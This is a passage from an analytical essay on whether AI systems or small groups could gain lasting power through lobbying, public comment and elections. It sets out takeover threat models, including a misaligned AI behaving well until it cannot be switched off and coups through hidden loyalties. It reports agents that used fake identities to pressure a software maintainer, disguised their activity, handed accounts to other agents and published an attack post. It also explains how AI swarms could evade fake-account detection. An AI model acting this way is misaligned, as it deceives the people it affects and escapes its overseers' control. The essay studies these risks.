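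A disclosure requirement would also cover the human intermediaries that Section 8319 leaves out. A speaker at a hearing could say that someone paid him, and the organiser would have to report who supplied the money, regardless of whether a person or an AI agent hired the speaker. The South Coast board would have learned who was behind the 20,000 emails before it voted, without having to decide whether any of them came from a machine. A sponsor could still route its money through a front group, so the law would have to require organisers to report the original source.

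## Could an AI system gain dangerous power through ordinary politics?

A hidden sponsor who wins one rezoning vote does limited harm, because a court can overturn the decision and voters can replace the council. Some researchers fear that an AI system, or a few people in control of one, could gain power that courts, voters and regulators could no longer take back. If this happened through lobbying and public comment, five things would have to be true:

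1. Some AI system or small group has aims that conflict with the public's.
2. Political influence would serve those aims, for instance by weakening oversight of AI or by securing land and electricity.
3. The system or group can obtain money, identities and human helpers.
4. Public institutions cannot tell its input from the public's.
5. Its gains accumulate faster than opponents can correct them.

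If each premise were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). The chance is probably higher because the premises probably aren't independent. For example, a system that can manage money and helpers can most likely write a convincing letter too. How much the argument depends on each premise varies with who is seeking power.

### A misaligned AI, a small group, or nobody

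In the most familiar account, a misaligned AI deceives people and then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others, for this scenario. The reasoning is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term aim, so a misaligned system would have a reason to acquire them and to behave well for as long as people could switch it off. The system could lobby during that period. If it expected a new inspection rule to expose it, it would want the rule to fail and would have no reason to reveal its interest.

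Tom Davidson and his co-authors worry more about people using AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that anyone seizing a country needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built in a loyalty that inspectors miss, or if only a few people can use the most capable models. Most of this lies outside ordinary politics, but plotters might use politics to prepare. A company could lobby for a contract to supply the armed forces with its systems, or against an audit that would reveal a hidden loyalty.

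One reader replied that such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to control it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that nobody plans. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. They think the second reason may matter more but is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without its people. The nearest example is a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to people it doesn't tax. If AI systems did most of the work and their profits supplied most of the revenue, other states could gradually become less responsive too. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI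 systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

Each step towards this could look sensible to the person taking it, since a company or government that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. This version doesn't require anyone to use a false name or have a conflicting aim. It depends mostly on the last premise, that people correct the drift too slowly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Politics could interrupt that progress. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a report on the American elections of November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data-centre development. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that companies can build elsewhere, but the votes show that people noticed a change and acted on it.

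### Agents that put pressure on people

The first premise is easy to accept when the actors are people, because many companies and political groups have had aims that conflicted with the public's. There is much less evidence about AI systems, and the two closest incidents concerned software projects rather than legislation.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a cyber-security exercise. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 such actions, spread across 10 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

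In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

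Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it was trying to solve the exercise it had been assigned. The institute had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI is unsure how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

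In the other incident, in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. Willison (2026), a programmer writing at the time, reports that the agent's account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh says, in a summary quoted in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), that the agent wrote and published the post autonomously to shame him into accepting its code. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody can know this without seeing the agent's instructions. The AI Incident Database lists a later post in which Shambaugh said the operator had come forward. The database's own headline describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the attack.

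If AISI's interpretation is right, the agent in its exercise had no aim beyond the task, which is far from having a hidden political programme. The exercise is still a good reason to doubt that an agent told to get a field rezoned would use only honest means. The maintainer could also protect himself by reading the code, regardless of who vouched for it, but a councillor who hears that forty residents are frightened of lorries has no equivalent way to check.

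### What political influence could achieve

Data centres often need a planning board's consent, so local influence is useful to anyone who wants more computing power. National influence could help them avoid inspections or limits on what AI agents may do without a person's approval.

The second aim is easier than it may seem, because lobbyists generally find it easier to block a change than to win one. NDTV Profit points out that a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. An AI system that wanted a new legal right, such as owning property, would have to win at every stage, but one that wanted to avoid inspections would only have to stop an inspection bill at one of them. Delaying the bill might be enough if the system became harder to control in the meantime.

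Once an inspection law had passed, the same obstacles would protect it, because its opponents would have to win at every stage to repeal it. Political influence is therefore most useful to a power-seeker before the rules exist.

### Money, identities and helpers

An AI agent normally spends its operator's money. Krook notes that a user has to give the agent card details or a login before it can hire anyone. Unlike a company or a rich individual, a misaligned system running its own campaign would have to divert its operator's money, or earn or steal some, and then keep it where it wouldn't raise suspicion.

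Online identities are much easier to get. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An influence campaign could in principle pass false identities between agents in the same way, even if somebody stopped the agent that created them. However, an account on a software site doesn't give an agent a home address or a place on the electoral roll.

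AI agents can hire people for errands through the hiring marketplaces, though few of those people are likely to live in any particular town. Some people may act without pay. Krook recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and he was later caught on royal grounds with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime. Chail was mentally ill and already intent on the attack, so the chatbot didn't recruit him. The case shows only that a machine's approval can help to move a vulnerable person towards a serious act, which is far less than it would take to assemble a reliable political organisation.

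These difficulties are a bigger obstacle to a secret campaign by a misaligned AI than to a small group, which can supply its own money, names and people.

### Swarms that imitate public opinion

Officials may find it hard to tell whether online opinion is real. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that this will get harder. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared aim while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, can work across several platforms, and need little human supervision.

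Software for finding fake accounts generally looks for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Members of a swarm could use different slang, post at different hours and spend months on ordinary conversation before mentioning the issue they were meant to influence. They could also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

Schroeder and colleagues present the political harms as conditional, and the best-known earlier operation gives some reason to doubt them. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that relying on human staff made such operations slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. However, AI would not necessarily help an operation reach people who don't already agree with it.

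A swarm of fake residents would have trouble with a council that checked addresses, but it could avoid the check by influencing real residents. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people change their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. If forty invented residents complained about a proposal in a town's online groups for six months, some real residents might come to agree and write to the council, and their letters would pass any check on the sender.

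A swarm could also silence opponents. Thousands of artificial accounts could harass a politician or a journalist while appearing to be spontaneous critics, and the target might leave public life before anyone discovered that the accounts were artificial. The attack on Shambaugh was a single blog post, and he responded by publicising it, but a part-time councillor with no staff who was targeted by a swarm might decide not to stand again.

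Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits. They expect attackers to respond by training AI swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover rather than to prevent it entirely. Federal rulemaking is better protected than online discussion because agencies respond to arguments, and a false consensus adds no new ones.

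### When gains outrun corrections

A campaign could win many decisions without ever gaining dangerous power. Suppose it wins *w* decisions a month, and opponents discover and reverse a share *r* of its existing gains each month. Suppose also that each existing gain helps it win a further *f* decisions a month. If it currently holds *S* gains, the monthly change is:

*w* + *fS* − *rS*

If a campaign wins *w* decisions a month without help from earlier gains, loses a fraction *r* of its gains each month, and wins *f* more decisions a month for each gain it holds, its gains level off at *w* ÷ (*r* − *f*) when *f* is smaller than *r*. For example, a campaign that wins two decisions a month and loses 10 percent of its gains each month will level off at 20 if old gains don't help it win new ones, or at 40 if each gain adds 0.05 decisions a month. But if each gain adds 0.12, the total will keep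 growing, reaching nearly 230 after five years.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the last premise, which requires some gains to make later ones easier to win or harder to reverse. A warehouse permit does little of either. A new data centre might do more, because its owner can spend the profits on further campaigns. Weaker disclosure rules might too, because opponents would find out less.

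Kulveit and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind, in which companies use money to shape policy that brings them more money, links the economy, the state and culture. They cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence both governments and public attitudes. They also warn that a remedy in one area can weaken another. If a state taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

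The tobacco example also poses a problem for the argument, because governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money. The industry's success attracted opponents, so *r* rose. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments still needed healthy workers and voters at the time, and that AI may remove that need. Their argument therefore depends less on how well companies lobby than on whether AI replaces most human work.

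### Lobbying with nothing to hide

An AI developer already has money, a legal identity, lobbyists and meetings with officials, so it doesn't need fake residents. If its policy staff use the company's own model to read bills and draft amendments, the model takes part in politics with all of these advantages. Officials know who is lobbying them, so their ability to recognise machine-written text no longer matters.

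The company itself may want something that harms the public. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. In that case, the model would be doing what the company wanted, and the problem would be ordinary corporate influence.

A less familiar problem is that the model's advice could be slanted without the company noticing. An analyst might ask it which of 200 amendments deserve attention. It might rank outside inspection of AI models as a grave threat and describe a clause letting AI agents control bank accounts as a technical detail. Each sentence in its memo might be defensible, and the analyst would be unlikely to suspect anything because she would expect her employer to dislike inspections anyway. If the official who received the company's proposal asked the same model to assess it, the slant would affect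 both sides.

A company could test for this bias by giving the model pairs of bills that differ only in whether they regulate AI or another product, such as medical devices. Consistently harsher advice on the AI bills would be a warning sign. Staff could also settle the company's position before reading the model's memo, or ask a competitor's model to review the memo, though models trained in similar ways may share a bias. Lobbying disclosure would not reveal the problem, because the company could truthfully report its client, its spending and the bills it discussed.

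An AI system might influence legislation through a small bias in work that people had asked it to do. This would require far less of the system than running a secret campaign, because it would need no money or helpers. The danger is hypothetical, and human review of every amendment would reduce it.

### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

People connected with AI companies are already spending large sums on politics in their own names. Much of the money goes through *super PACs*, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

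The two largest networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose donations are not OpenAI's own. Public First supports stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

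| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million at the time of Scripps News' report |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

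The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's report in the days after the election. The spending figures don't include what AI companies pay their lobbyists, which the companies report separately.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises WIRED reporting, says the group lost most of its competitive races. Both networks concentrated on the primaries. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cites an analysis by The Intercept that put their primary spending at $50.7 million. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

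Leading the Future's most prominent success was probably the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the June primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so the amount spent can't explain the result. His defeat also mobilised advocates of AI safety. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the network had spent against Bores.

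Political spending didn't always win policy support or elections. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. In South, Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a seat her party had expected to keep, despite backing from two industry-linked committees. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives their combined spending on her race, while NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's share at more than $4.1 million.

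Public hostility to AI may have contributed to such defeats. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned successfully against data centres in several states. It also reports a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have hurt Republican candidates regardless of who paid for their advertising.

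The elections are therefore evidence against the idea that money can easily buy control of AI policy, but weaker evidence against the idea that it can block legislation. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His side needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and friendly relations with members in safe seats may be quite useful for that.

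Some of the money is also hard to trace, and voters can't punish a candidate for taking AI money they don't know about. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors, and HR NEWS says the side that wants stricter rules has a transparency problem too.

### Why politics may be a poor route to power

The slowness of politics is a much bigger obstacle to a plan to acquire new powers through legislation than to one that only needs regulation to arrive late. Most attempts to change policy fail even when well funded, and a power-seeker might wait years for a result that the next legislature could reverse. But delay is less of a problem for software that is cheap to run, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to stay in online communities for long periods, gradually shifting discussion. Slow institutions also take longer to correct mistakes.

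Opponents can use AI too. An environmental group can use it to search a bill for hidden favours, and an agency can use it to look for coordinated comments. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest campaigners can match malicious swarms, because social media rewards outrage and honest people won't impersonate others. These disadvantages should matter less in a court or a rulemaking.

Rivalry also leaves some interests unrepresented. Leading the Future and Public First fought each other over regulation, but NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI" with mostly tech money behind them. If every side of a dispute relies on AI companies for money or software, competition between the sides won't protect people from something all the companies want. The 43 cities that restricted data centres are a more reassuring example, because their residents didn't need an AI company's support.

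Exposure can ruin a deceptive campaign, as it has for several sponsors of fake grassroots groups. It is less likely to deter an agent with disposable identities, which has no reputation to lose. Schroeder and colleagues say some manipulators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake start to distrust the real ones. A sponsor may also get what it wanted before anyone finds out. The power plant in New Orleans, for example, kept its approval after the paid actors were exposed. Exposure would still be a serious threat to a misaligned AI whose developer could identify it, since the developer could shut it down.

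The most serious doubt is whether a system capable of all this would bother with politics, since it might be quicker to steal money, break into computers or persuade its operators to give it more access. But a system can combine such methods with influence over people. In AISI's exercise, the agent tried to manipulate a maintainer because its technical plan needed a person's approval. Lawful power is also harder to take away than stolen power, because the police will defend rights granted by law.

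That advantage matters only to an actor that expects to last long enough to benefit from it. A company or political faction can plan for ten years, but an AI model that its developer will soon replace has little reason to begin a ten-year campaign unless it expects later models to share its aims.
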